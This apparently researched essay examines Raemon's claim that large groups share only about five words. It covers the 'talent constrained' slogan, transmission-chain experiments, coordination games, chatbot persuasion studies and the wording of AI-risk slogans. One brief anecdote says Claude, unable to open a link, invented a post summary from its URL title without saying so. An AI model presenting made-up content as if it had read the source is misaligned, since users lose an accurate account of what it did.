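# "You Have About Five Words": how messages shrink in AI safety communication

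## What the 2019 post claims and where it came from

The five-word limit is the claim that a message meant to coordinate thousands of people, by getting them to act on the same understanding of a plan or idea, shrinks to about five words. Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, made the claim in *You Get About Five Words*, a post of a few hundred words dated 12 March 2019. Arnold is a team member and moderator at LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and has organised projects for its community since 2011. The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a message board for effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. A case from that movement prompted the post, though Arnold named it only in comments.

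Arnold explained in the comments that the claim concerns how much detail a shared plan can depend on, and doesn't limit how many people can take part in one. It describes what tends to happen when nobody has made a special effort to keep the detail intact.

### The scale

Arnold works up to the number by asking how many words of shared understanding a group of each size can have.

- With one other person, talk is nearly unlimited. At 100 words a minute a speaker gets through 6,000 words an hour, or 18,000 in three hours. Arnold's total for a year of workdays is 4.3 million words, which implies about 240 days (18,000 × 240 = 4.32 million). The listener can also ask questions, and the speaker can clear up a confusion on the spot.
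- Real conversation of this kind works with up to four people. The evidence is one anecdote: the small organisation where Arnold worked considered hiring a fifth person, found that it would be very costly, and waited.
- Ten people have to fall back on reading, or on listening to a monologue. Arnold allows them about 200,000 words and calls this a couple of books, though at the post's own 50,000 words a book it is four. The writer now has to hope that the text happens to deal with whatever confuses these ten readers.
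- A hundred people may each read several books' worth, but they won't read the same books. What they have in common is closer to several blog posts, which might add up to one book if the hundred are "nerds".
- A thousand people share one blog post, or a post's worth of jargon that more or less explains itself. Arnold guessed in a comment at what happens when a book reaches 1,000 people: 10 to 50 read it with care, about 100 read it, a couple of hundred skim it, and the rest pick up a few points secondhand.
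- Thousands of people share about five words.

The decline is very uneven. Going from one partner to ten reduces the number of words by a factor of about twenty. Arnold elsewhere put a blog post at 1,000 to 2,000 words, so the last step, down to five words, is a reduction by a factor of 200 to 400, for an audience that may be only a few times larger. The post gives no argument for such a sharp drop at that point. It opens with a warning that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", and the LessWrong version adds that readers should take it "seriously but not literally".

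The numbers are made up, but Arnold told one commenter that the amounts of text deserve more confidence than the group sizes. Looking at how messages succeed and fail, Arnold saw them cluster at a few lengths (a book, a blog post, a phrase) and was sure that at some point the budget falls to between three and six words. Whether that happens at 1,000 people or 50,000 was much more of a guess. In comments, Arnold explained "five" by the limits of working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. The reviewer Daniel Filan later complained that the post itself never justified the figure.

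### From four words to five

In a 2026 follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?*, Arnold credits the idea to Catherine Olsson. Olsson had been lamenting that ideas spread as in the game of telephone, and that any nuanced message ends up as four or five words. The first estimate, which Arnold remembered as off-the-cuff, was four words for a group of 100,000.

Arnold kept the word count but lowered the group size. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, titled *You Have About Five Words*, Arnold explained that EA had about a thousand people and its important concepts were already losing their nuance. Arnold qualified this observation about a single movement by noting that EA had many nuanced concepts, and its members had to reduce each one to a jargon term to keep track of them all. A thousand people with only one idea to share might well do better.

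Arnold first published the post as "You Have Four Words", after considering "you only have 5 words" and "you have less than seven words". Arnold soon called the choice "a somewhat ironic failure", because many people would remember only the title, which gave an exact count for a number that the post's first line called invented. Adding "about" fixed this and made the title one word longer. "Have" later became "get" after a smaller discussion on LessWrong, where one commenter preferred "get" because it suggests a ration that a writer cannot exceed by arguing harder. Arnold was neutral about the change but worried that people would struggle to find a post whose title kept changing. The Effective Altruism Forum copy still uses "have".

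### "EA is talent constrained"

The phrase that prompted the post was four words long and goes back to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, thought at the time that the EA movement was too fixated on money. The movement had grown out of the question of how to spend money to do the most good, and its most distinctive career path was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay.

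80,000 Hours argued that many fields were no longer short of money. It defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than a donation the size of the worker's salary. It gave AI safety research as one example. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million and other funders were waiting, but the skills took years to acquire and few people had them. It also asked four biomedical research professors how much annual funding they would trade for one especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions.

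By Arnold's account, many readers concluded that EA needed talented people. Plenty of them had good reason to think they were talented, so they applied for jobs, and most did not get one. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post, describes applying for 20 positions in 12 months without an offer. It includes a bitter parody of the movement's message, in which the movement says it is desperate for people and then, twenty applications later, explains that it meant capable people, not the applicant.

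80,000 Hours had already tried to correct the misreading in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), four months before Arnold's post. The article called the confusion "partly our fault" and said that fields usually lack people with specific profiles rather than talent in general. Examples included machine learning researchers who can do field-defining work and also understand AI safety, and people able to run the operations of a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. Narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people *can't* easily contribute, which is roughly the opposite of what the slogan had led readers to infer. The article added that a typical hiring round accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an organisation three times as keen to hire as usual would turn most of them away.

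The case is a good but imperfect example of compression, the loss of detail as people skim, remember and repeat a message, because some of the loss happened inside the original article. The definition depends on X, but the title and most of the headings omit X and refer to talent in general. Arnold reread the article later in 2019 and was no longer sure that it spelled out the distinction that caused the trouble. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note at the top warning that the page could mislead anyone who read it without the clarification.

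Retiring the phrase did not end the complaint either. In a February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, commenter Nick Laing still saw a mismatch between telling people the world needs them to work on AI and having too few jobs for the good people who want to. This complaint may have less to do with wording. If organisations lack the managers to take on more staff, the same people would be without work even if everyone understood the message perfectly.

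### Who answers for the short version

Arnold ends the post without giving advice. He asks what the world would look like if it were full of complicated problems that needed many people to solve, and answers that it would look like this one. One critic thought the post implied that people should coordinate around simpler slogans, and objected that the obvious alternative was to grow more slowly and insist on quality. In a LessWrong thread in July 2019, Arnold accepted "scale up more carefully" as a reasonable summary and admitted that the post should have stated its practical lessons outright.

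Arnold advised writers to include the detail but also to make sure that the idea degrades gracefully, meaning that it remains true and useful after most of the detail has gone. Some ideas predictably do harm once people reduce them to a title or a memorable line. Arnold compared ideas to water running downhill towards simplicity. A writer can't stop the flow but can shape the hill so that the idea comes to rest in a simple form that is still worth having. Arnold thought this important enough that a community should hold its thought leaders accountable for it.

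The other lesson was that readers should assume that they and the people around them have missed detail, and should check what an author wrote before passing it on or getting angry about it. Arnold had a personal reason to think this applies to careful readers. Arnold had once studied a long critique of effective altruism, written detailed responses to it and run a meetup partly inspired by it. Arnold later remembered only that the critique said the charity evaluator GiveWell was like a Ponzi scheme and that this was bad, but not why the comparison mattered or how it was supposed to generalise.

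A commenter in the July thread objected to the demand on writers. The commenter agreed that someone building a mass movement is responsible for the five-word version of the manifesto, because a movement leader's job includes dealing with people who will retain only five words. But an intellectual's job, the commenter argued, is first to get the theory right and then to explain it clearly to anyone with the time and inclination to learn. Both are already very hard. Having to prevent misunderstandings among people who never meant to make the effort would compete with getting the theory right, which everything else depends on. The commenter thought the EA and rationalist communities had been trying to be mass movements and serious intellectual projects at once, and had noticed too late that the two had incompatible requirements.

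Arnold conceded much of this. The advice applies more to mass movements than to small intellectual groups, and EA looked more like a mass movement than LessWrong, where Arnold counted perhaps 100 to 200 serious contributors. A physicist who works alone can ignore the problem, but one who wants ten colleagues to follow the work is limited to something like 200,000 words. That physicist also has a selfish reason to use them well, since colleagues who understand a theory can find its mistakes. Arnold left open how much effort to put into this and thought each thinker could decide differently.

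Preferring to be right is therefore a weak defence in the case that started the argument. 80,000 Hours was giving a movement career advice that it hoped readers would act on, so even by the commenter's standard it is responsible for the short version. The two sides did not agree on the harder cases, which are essays written as theory that a movement later turns into a slogan.

### Whether everyone has to make the same choice

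A commenter in the thread also questioned the word "coordinate". A shared message matters most when people must all make the *same* choice, and the commenter asked Arnold to show that these problems require this. The commenter cited the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone or join the others in hunting a stag.

Suppose a stag hunt fails unless everyone joins. If one of 100 hunters defects, the other 99 get nothing, so it is worth giving up a lot, perhaps even some accuracy, to get all 100 behind one simple plan. Now suppose instead that $n$ hunters bring home $n^{1.1}$ stags in total. A hundred hunters get about 158, and 99 get about 157. Cooperation still helps, but losing one hunter makes little difference, and the group may gain more by letting everybody look for a better theory of hunting than by making sure they all use the same,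 possibly worse, one. The commenter thought real life was mostly like the second case, and suspected that people often used "it's a coordination problem" as an excuse for choices they had made on other grounds.

Arnold replied that the all-or-nothing version was a simplification and that he had mainly been thinking of norms. Partial agreement on norms is possible, but when groups push different ones in the same space, people keep annoying one another and losing track of what they are supposed to do. The commenter answered that this is a different game, usually called the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want different things and have to find a way to live together. Arnold agreed that this might be the better description, but kept the advice from the original position that someone who thinks others are failing to cooperate should check whether they have made a simple mistake and,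 if they haven't, either persuade them or find out from them what is wrong with the plan.

"EA is talent constrained" fits neither version of the hunt, because it didn't call for a thousand people to make the same choice. 80,000 Hours had noted in 2015 that a community can unite behind funding gaps fairly easily, because anyone's money will fill them, whereas with talent gaps everyone should be doing something different. Each person had to work out whether their own skills were among the scarce ones, and the phrase that reached them left out the information that would have helped.

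## Why messages shrink, and whether the limit is five words

In the 2026 follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?*, Arnold supposes that a reader with no particular reason to care gives a message one brief moment of attention, and that only what fits into that moment gets through. He guesses that working memory limits how much fits, though he is less confident about this than about the single moment of attention. By his reading of the research, working memory has room for about five chunks, with estimates running from four to seven. A chunk is one unit held in mind, which may be a word, a phrase or a familiar idea.

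For a message to spread, readers have to not only understand it but also remember it and pass it on, usually while making some other point. For example, people who say "politics is the mindkiller", a LessWrong slogan about how badly people reason when politics comes up, usually go on to add "therefore" and a conclusion of their own. The two ideas have to share the same few slots, so a message of five to seven words may shrink to two or three.

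Arnold's example is "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone", where ML stands for machine learning. He expects people to shorten it to "AI will kill us" or just "AI doom". The five-word version is about a system far more capable than people and built with machine learning, and "would" makes the claim conditional on somebody building it. "AI will kill us" is a flat prediction about AI in general, so someone might think they had refuted it by pointing to a harmless chatbot. "AI doom" names a topic without making a claim, so people can use it whether they believe the original sentence or think it is nonsense.

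### Five chunks or five words

The range of four to seven matches two psychological estimates. George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven" put the span of immediate memory at about seven chunks, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the capacity is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Both estimates describe people trying to remember short lists in a laboratory, not distracted readers of an essay, so the match with Arnold's number is only suggestive. Miller also stressed that people can hold more by packing more into each chunk, which makes it hard to state the limit as a number of words.

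Daniel Filan raised this problem after reviewing the post for LessWrong's Annual Review, in which users reassess older posts. He accepted the core argument that a larger audience includes more people who won't work to understand the message, and who are too far away to ask a question or see the speaker's face. But he objected to the number, which is the easiest thing to take away from the post. He asked why it was five, whether "about" allowed for a factor of 2, 10, or 100, and whether the limit began at hundreds of people or at millions and tightened further for billions. He concluded that a careful reader had no reason to believe the number except trust in Arnold.

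Arnold replied that he was fairly confident the limit was five words, give or take two, for a large enough audience, based on working-memory research and the slogans he had seen spread. Filan's question about group size remains open.

Filan then asked whether a chunk could be much bigger than a word. Arnold thought that a chunk people often need to talk about eventually becomes a word. Filan thought this changed the post's message, because a limit of five concepts that could each eventually get a word is much looser than a limit of five existing words. Arnold answered that a speaker can only use words that are already popular, and suggested that words are mostly a subset of chunks, since people can also think in chunks they have never named. Filan asked whether five chunks would then come to more than five words. Arnold said yes, though he had heard that the number of chunks might be closer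 to four.

Given this concession, the limit in words depends on which words they are and who is listening. Arnold counted "politics is the mindkiller" as two chunks for a newcomer, who takes in "is" and "the" without effort, but "Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples", which is also four words long, as about four. Another commenter suggested that "yes in my backyard", the slogan of people who want more housing built, is now a single chunk for anyone familiar with it. They added that a slogan probably gets simpler as it becomes one chunk, and picks up connotations that differ from person to person. A thousand people could then repeat the same phrase without agreeing on what it means, and counting the words would not reveal the disagreement.

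The same commenter noted that songs are easier to remember than ordinary sentences, but gave an example of one that lost its qualification anyway. "Mury" is a Polish adaptation of a Catalan protest song about overthrowing oppressors. The Polish version also warned against using the language of liberation to justify new oppression. Polish protesters took up the song but mostly skipped the warning, which frustrated its author.

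Arnold's argument therefore supports a limit of a few familiar ideas better than a limit of five words. Even the limit of a few ideas is a hypothesis about what people can attend to at one moment, and applying it to what happens when people pass a message on requires separate evidence.

### What retelling does to a message

Psychologists study this with transmission chains, experiments in which each person retells a message to the next, as in the game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people who discussed triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial. The first person in each chain read six media articles about it for 18 minutes and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The conversations had no time limit and people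 could ask questions, so listeners had a much better chance of understanding than someone skimming a post.

In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 units of information, each a single point such as a particular side effect in mice. Thirteen reached the second person, and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way introduced seven new units, two of which also reached the end, so the final message had five units. The match with Arnold's five words is probably a coincidence, because each unit was a whole statement and this was only one chain.

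The pattern of losses fits the working-memory explanation only in part. If memory capacity alone explained the losses, people would lose a lot until the message was small enough to hold in mind, and very little after that. Across the 15 chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions, but each remaining unit still had about a one-in-five chance of disappearing at every later step. At that rate, the decline doesn't stop at five, and only about a fifth of the remaining units survive seven more retellings ($0.8^7 \approx 0.21$).

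Coordination depends more on how much the chains had in common than on how much each one kept. Moussaïd and colleagues compared the chains in pairs. On average, a first reader didn't mention 53% of the units that another first reader mentioned, although both had just read the same six articles. By the tenth position, the figure was 87%. One chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage. This is the best experimental support for the direction of Arnold's claim, because chains that started from the same articles ended up with little in common. But the experiment didn't vary the size of the group, so it can't show where on Arnold's scale the drop occurs.

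The messages also became more alarming, because positive statements faded faster than negative ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth person made about 11% as many positive statements as the first and about 24% as many negative ones. The paper's finding that even a neutral message can push a group towards an extreme view comes from computer simulations rather than from the participants.

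In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether a message's growing alarm depends on its topic and whether the original text can correct it. They had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. The share of negative statements rose along the nuclear chains but did not rise significantly along the food-additive ones. At the sixth position, the researchers split each chain between two people and showed one of them the original articles. The people who saw the articles distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.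 The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a slogan by linking to the original essay, because readers may get more of the facts right and still pass on the same impression.

Alarm doesn't grow at every retelling. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) looked at a single step, in which people read the triclosan articles and wrote a message to inform someone else. Negative statements made up 36% of the articles, 43% of the messages from an unstressed control group, and 37% of the messages from people who had just done a stressful public-speaking task. Even the control group's increase is ambiguous, because these writers mostly left out neutral background, and their share of positive statements also rose, from 9% to 13%. Excluding neutral statements, about 77% of the statements in their messages were negative,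 compared with about 80% in the articles.

All these experiments probably exaggerate the losses, because each person hears the message from only one other person, while a member of a real movement may hear it from many. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, describes one in which people who learned once from each of two others passed on more than people who learned twice from the same person. *It happened to a friend of a friend*, a study of rumours, modelled the spread of one detail, the claim that the story comes from a credible friend of a friend. The detail could not spread when each person heard the rumour from one source, but it persisted over long chains when each person heard it from three. That detail was often inaccurate, however. Repetition protects whatever many people are already repeating, which in Arnold's example would be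 "AI doom" rather than the sentence it came from.

### Groups that share much more

Some very large groups share far more than five words. A commenter on LessWrong told Arnold that he was massively underestimating the upper bound, and described a religious group of about two million people who recite a 245-word creed twice a day. They meet every week to read aloud from an 80,000-word text, finishing it each year. Many members study a much larger body of interpretation full time, and fine details of it affect how the group behaves.

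Arnold agreed that people will read a long text when an organisation arranges it and everyone can see everyone else reading. He thought the difficulty would come when the group needed to change the text. Any campaign to amend it would be political, and would itself have to spread through short messages unless the organisation had built another way to make changes. Another commenter doubted that most believers coordinate on the details of scripture, and thought they mainly follow a few short instructions such as "go to church".

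Someone else argued that it was a mistake to think of coordination as one person rationing out words, citing Walmart, which coordinates 2.2 million people directly. Arnold guessed from his own experience at another supermarket that Walmart relies mostly on oral tradition. The manager there gave new staff a speech that began and ended with the company's four virtues, and a colleague then spent several weeks showing Arnold the actual work and correcting him. Years later he still had some feel for the cash register and remembered four words, "integrity, respect, teamwork, responsibility", though he had also written a song about them.

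The supermarket shows how a hierarchy avoids the limit. Nobody has to explain the bakery to a million people, because each worker learns a job from someone nearby and doesn't need to understand the other jobs it fits with. Another commenter made a similar point about credit cards, which millions of people use under contracts and laws that hardly anyone has read. In both cases, people who share little knowledge cooperate in complicated ways. This counts against the idea that complicated cooperation needs a complicated shared message, but less against Arnold's claim about how much a large group shares.

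A short message can also persuade people to read a long one. Arnold's examples were clickbait headlines and "Read the Bible, it'll change your life", a seven-word message that sometimes gets people to read a much longer text. But when the short message is only an invitation, people who don't read further learn almost nothing about the content.

Arnold's general answer was that hierarchy, oral tradition, smaller groups and social pressure to read are special efforts with their own drawbacks, and so fall outside the claim. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a defender can explain away any group that shares more than a few ideas by finding some effort it made. A fair test would require defining in advance what counts as effort, then checking whether groups without it share only a few ideas.

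### Growing a group slowly

An experiment by Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), tested one such effort. Groups of 12 people who could not talk to each other played a version of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each player chose a number $x$ from 1 to 7, and the lowest number that anyone chose, $m$, affected everyone's pay:

$$\text{pay in dollars} = 0.20 + 0.20m - 0.10x$$

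If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 90 cents. If one player chooses 1, those who chose 7 lose 30 cents each, while the cautious player earns 30. Everyone would prefer that all players choose 7, but choosing it only makes sense for someone who trusts all the others to do the same. In earlier experiments, 86% of pairs coordinated on 7, but no group of six or more did.

Weber ran five groups that started with 12 players, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. Other groups began with two players and added newcomers slowly, nearly always one at a time. In nine of these, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round. When these nine groups reached 12 players, everyone was still choosing 7 in three of them, and the lowest choice had dropped to 1 in another three. In three further groups, newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1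 in all three by the time they had eight players.

This supports the critic who told Arnold that the alternative to simpler slogans was slower growth. It also shows that a short list of numbers can be enough information for newcomers, provided that everyone knows they have seen it. But the number of groups was small, and growth failed about as often as it fully succeeded. If each group is treated as one observation, the evidence that slow growth worked better than starting large is only borderline ($p = 0.1$, one-tailed). Twelve people choosing a number is also very different from thousands trying to follow a plan. And people may not be patient enough to grow slowly. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide how fast to add people. All four went too fast at first, and two then started again more slowly and succeeded.

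### Whether chatbots lift the limit

The word limit on Arnold's scale shrinks partly because one person can't hold thousands of conversations, but a chatbot can. One LessWrong commenter imagined a leader explaining a plan to a language model in millions of words. The model would then talk to each member of the organisation separately, clear up their confusions, and refer any new ones to the leader. The commenter suspected that members wouldn't keep talking long enough unless the models became more entertaining.

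The nearest evidence comes from studies of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. On policy questions, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

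More information worked better here, despite the advice to be brief, but these were paid participants in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Arnold's limit is about people who haven't agreed to listen. Evidence and reasoning may also matter more than the number of words. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. Telling the chatbot to be concise cut its side of a conversation from 1,226 words to 588, still over a hundred times the length of a slogan, without detectably weakening the effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did weaken the effect.

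When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They noted that limited attention has always made it hard to change many people's opinions for long, and that AI doesn't obviously remove this obstacle.

A field experiment suggests that persuasion depends heavily on getting people to have the conversation at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to chatbots for eight weeks. Some got a version that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The researchers argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because chatbots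 can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argued that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

Chatbots therefore let one speaker talk to any number of people, but the number who will listen is probably still limited. They might help most inside an organisation that can require its members to take part, though that is again a special effort in Arnold's sense. Even then, the members might not come away with the same understanding. These studies measured agreement, belief and donations, and two people can move equally far towards a policy for unrelated reasons. Such agreement is enough to win a vote, but not to carry out a plan whose details each person has to know. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense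 of having learned a lot, so asking members whether they understood the plan would not be enough to establish that they did.

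## Writing short public messages about AI risk

In a comment under *You Get About Five Words*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger known for very long posts on Covid and AI, said he thinks about which five or so words he wants readers to remember from a post, and which ones he expects them to remember. These words are often the title. His examples included "Outside, social distance, wear mask" for his writing on Covid and "middle management destroys your soul" for his writing on large organisations.

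Mowshowitz gave two possible five-word summaries of an essay on blaming people for harm without crediting them for good. "Unintentional harms count, benefits don't" describes the moral rule, while "Counting only harms destroys action" is an objection to it. Someone who remembers only the first might think Mowshowitz agrees with the rule.

Mowshowitz thought the central problem for longer texts was how to create building blocks that each contain far more than five words but can be shortened to five when necessary. A reader who has forgotten why a section's conclusion holds can then still use the conclusion to follow the rest. This helps people who read the essay, but it does less for an audience of thousands, who may remember only five words from the whole essay.

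Writers can also misjudge what strangers will infer from a phrase. In *Extrapolating from Five Words*, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2023) proposed testing phrases on a language model. He got the idea by accident when he asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise one of his posts from a link. Claude could not open links, so it made up a summary from the title in the web address, and the summary was fairly accurate.

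The writer starts a new chat, gives the model only the short phrase, asks what its author means by it, and compares the answer with the intended meaning. Worley tried "the problem of the criterion matters", which refers to an old puzzle in philosophy. People need a standard for telling what they know, but they must already know something to choose one. Claude's explanation was roughly what he would expect a reader to take away. But when he asked Claude what he would have written under a given title, the answer included a claim he would never make, that people can solve the problem well enough to have objective criteria for knowledge.

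Worley also ran the test in reverse and asked Claude for a short phrase. He thought its suggestion, "uncertainty undermines knowledge", might be better than anything he had come up with. But when he asked Claude to expand that phrase, the expansion mostly left out the problem of the criterion and added some claims he hadn't intended.

Commenters found several weaknesses in this test. Worley tried "matters" and "important" in the same chat, so Claude could compare them, but real readers see only one wording. A model also tends to give a generic reading, though most messages are for a particular audience. Someone replied that a user can ask the model to answer as a scientist or a conspiracy theorist. Another commenter asked for a study showing that such answers match those of real people, but nobody in the thread supplied one. Claude also had background knowledge of the problem of the criterion,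 which most people lack. The test is an easy way to catch a bad misreading, but a good result is weak evidence that the public will understand.

The same thread discussed "wear a mask". One commenter complained that people had interpreted it in very strange ways and there was still no better short phrase. Someone replied that it was too vague, because many people wore masks that did little, and too demanding, because people wore them outdoors but took them off at home with visitors. "Wear an N95 near people" would have been more precise. But N95 masks, which filter fine particles, were scarce at first, and people who couldn't get one might have worn no mask.

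### "Pause AI"

Campaigners face a similar choice between broad and precise wording, a main topic of jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023). Elmore organises protests for a pause in AI development, and Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Both had attended a protest at Meta's San Francisco building that September, where Miles's sign read only "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign.

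One participant cited Arnold's post, pointed out that "Pause AI" leaves three words to spare, and suggested "PauseAI: but not sure". Another called this "a terrible idea", arguing that expressing general uncertainty wastes words that could narrow the demand, as in "Pause Frontier AI", "Pause AGI" or "Pause God-like AI". Frontier AI means the most capable current systems, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Elmore agreed but didn't want technical words, and she thought extra qualifiers could confuse people who already had basically the right idea. "But not sure" also doesn't make clear whether the speaker doubts the danger or only the remedy.

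Miles wanted some uncertainty on the sign because, he said, it felt almost dishonest to yell for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. Elmore replied that the audience takes away the more general message that AI is dangerous and that there is a feasible solution they can support. When Miles suggested that a group seeking wide support might have to sacrifice some correctness, she answered that it sacrifices specificity instead. "Pause AI" leaves out how long the pause should last, but a less specific statement can still be true. She thought slogans about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, were riskier because people who misunderstand them can hear the opposite of what the speaker wants.

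Miles worried that people would take "Pause AI" to mean all AI, including narrow and fairly safe systems that could improve or save many lives. Elmore said she did mean development and deployment, because she wanted developers to have to prove that AI was safe, rather than critics to prove that it was dangerous. So she intended something close to the reading that worried Miles. He thought most AI was good and AGI was the exception, so for him the slogan left out the most important distinction, the one between AGI and other AI.

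Elmore's defence works for people who, like her, would welcome most versions of a pause. If someone like Miles, who would oppose several of them, carried the sign, the message would be incorrect as well as unspecific.

Polls don't settle how the public understands "Pause AI". In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults, 67% favoured a pause and 16% opposed it. But the question described a temporary pause that would apply only to systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and only until stronger regulations are in place. "Pause AI" omits all three conditions. The result is evidence of support for something closer to Miles's position than to a general pause on AI.

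### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, put much more into the six-word title of their 2025 book. *IABIED and Memetic Engineering*, an October 2025 LessWrong post that abbreviates the title to its initials, argues that it had to convey two points. One is that artificial superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The other is that it makes no difference who builds it. The post's author thought every word was necessary, and going through them one at a time mostly supports this:

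- "If" makes the claim conditional. People can accept it without believing that superintelligence is coming soon, or at all.
- "Anyone" rules out the hope that a careful company or a friendly government would be an exception.
- "Builds" places the danger in creating the system, not in criminals or armies misusing it.
- "It" stands for superintelligence, but only for readers who already know that.
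- "Everyone" includes the builders, so winning a race to build it would be no protection.
- "Dies" is literal. The authors mean extinction, not unemployment or a loss of political power.

The post's author admitted that "it" was ambiguous but saw no obvious fix, because most of the title's intended readers don't know that "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. Anyone who shortens the title further will probably keep "everyone dies", which leaves out the condition and the cause.

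Even the complete title omits important conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Mowshowitz adds two bracketed phrases to the title, "superintelligence" and "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". He would also put "probably" before "dies", but otherwise agrees. The condition about techniques may matter more than the "probably", because it leaves open the possibility that people could build superintelligence safely after learning much more, which the title alone seems to rule out.

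Critics mostly attacked the certainty of the book's title. In *The title is reasonable* (2025), Arnold described some who accused Yudkowsky and Soares of exaggerating and others who thought their overconfidence would make everyone worried about AI less credible. He replied that the two clearly believe the title, so it isn't a dishonest exaggeration, and that he saw no obvious mistakes in their reasoning. He had more sympathy for people who might have agreed with a similar view but disliked seeing the most extreme and simplistic one get the attention. He thought someone who believes "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" should argue for that in public.

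Arnold also thought that many objections didn't contradict the thesis. He took "it" to mean AI smart enough to confidently defeat humanity, which leaves room for the narrow biomedical systems that the authors have some hope for. Someone who expects the science to improve greatly, or a company to stop in time, is disputing whether anyone will build such a system under present conditions, but may still accept what would follow if someone did.

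This is a good defence of the book but a weaker one of the title, because it depends on conditions that the title leaves out. By Arnold's own account of how messages spread, most people will see only the short version and won't know that the book already allows for their objection. Some people would still disagree with the claim even if every condition were stated. One LessWrong commenter put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% and the chance that a takeover would cause human extinction at about 30%, which gives about a 14% chance of both. Someone with those estimates may be extremely worried about AI and still think "everyone dies" is probably false.

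Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they don't mean the title to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink a vial of poison. People understand that such warnings allow for a miracle. But the friend can see the vial, while someone who comes across the title may not know what "it" is.

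*IABIED and Memetic Engineering* also raises a worry about honesty. Its author thought the book was written to convince the people the public listens to, while the title was chosen to stick in everyone else's minds, and asked whether that counts as propaganda if the writers believe their case. The author had no better answer than what the book seems to do, which is to put as much of the meaning as possible into the title and include the full argument for anyone willing to check it.

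### Terms that stand in for an argument

Another way to deal with an unclear "it" is to find a better name for the danger, as Arnold tried to do in *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"* (2025). People disagree about what intelligence is, and he thought language models at the time did difficult mental work mostly by knowing a lot and matching patterns. He worried instead about an AI that keeps trying after it fails (relentless), finds many resources and uses them in unusual ways (resourceful), and can look at a problem in an entirely new way (creative).

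The investor Paul Graham had used "relentlessly resourceful" to describe good startup founders. Arnold admitted that Graham's phrase was much nicer to say, but he kept "creative" because some obstacles can be overcome only by seeing the problem in a new way. His full description of the danger, "inhuman processes with superhuman relentless creative resourcefulness", is more informative than "superintelligence" but harder to repeat. It is seven words long, and Arnold called it a mouthful but hadn't yet tried to cut it below five.

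"P(doom)", a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, spreads easily but conveys little. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces it to an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s and lists some well-known answers, including about 95–100% for Yudkowsky and 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. These numbers may not be comparable, because the people giving them may be answering different questions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, pointed out that the term could mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years or within 80–200 years, among other things.

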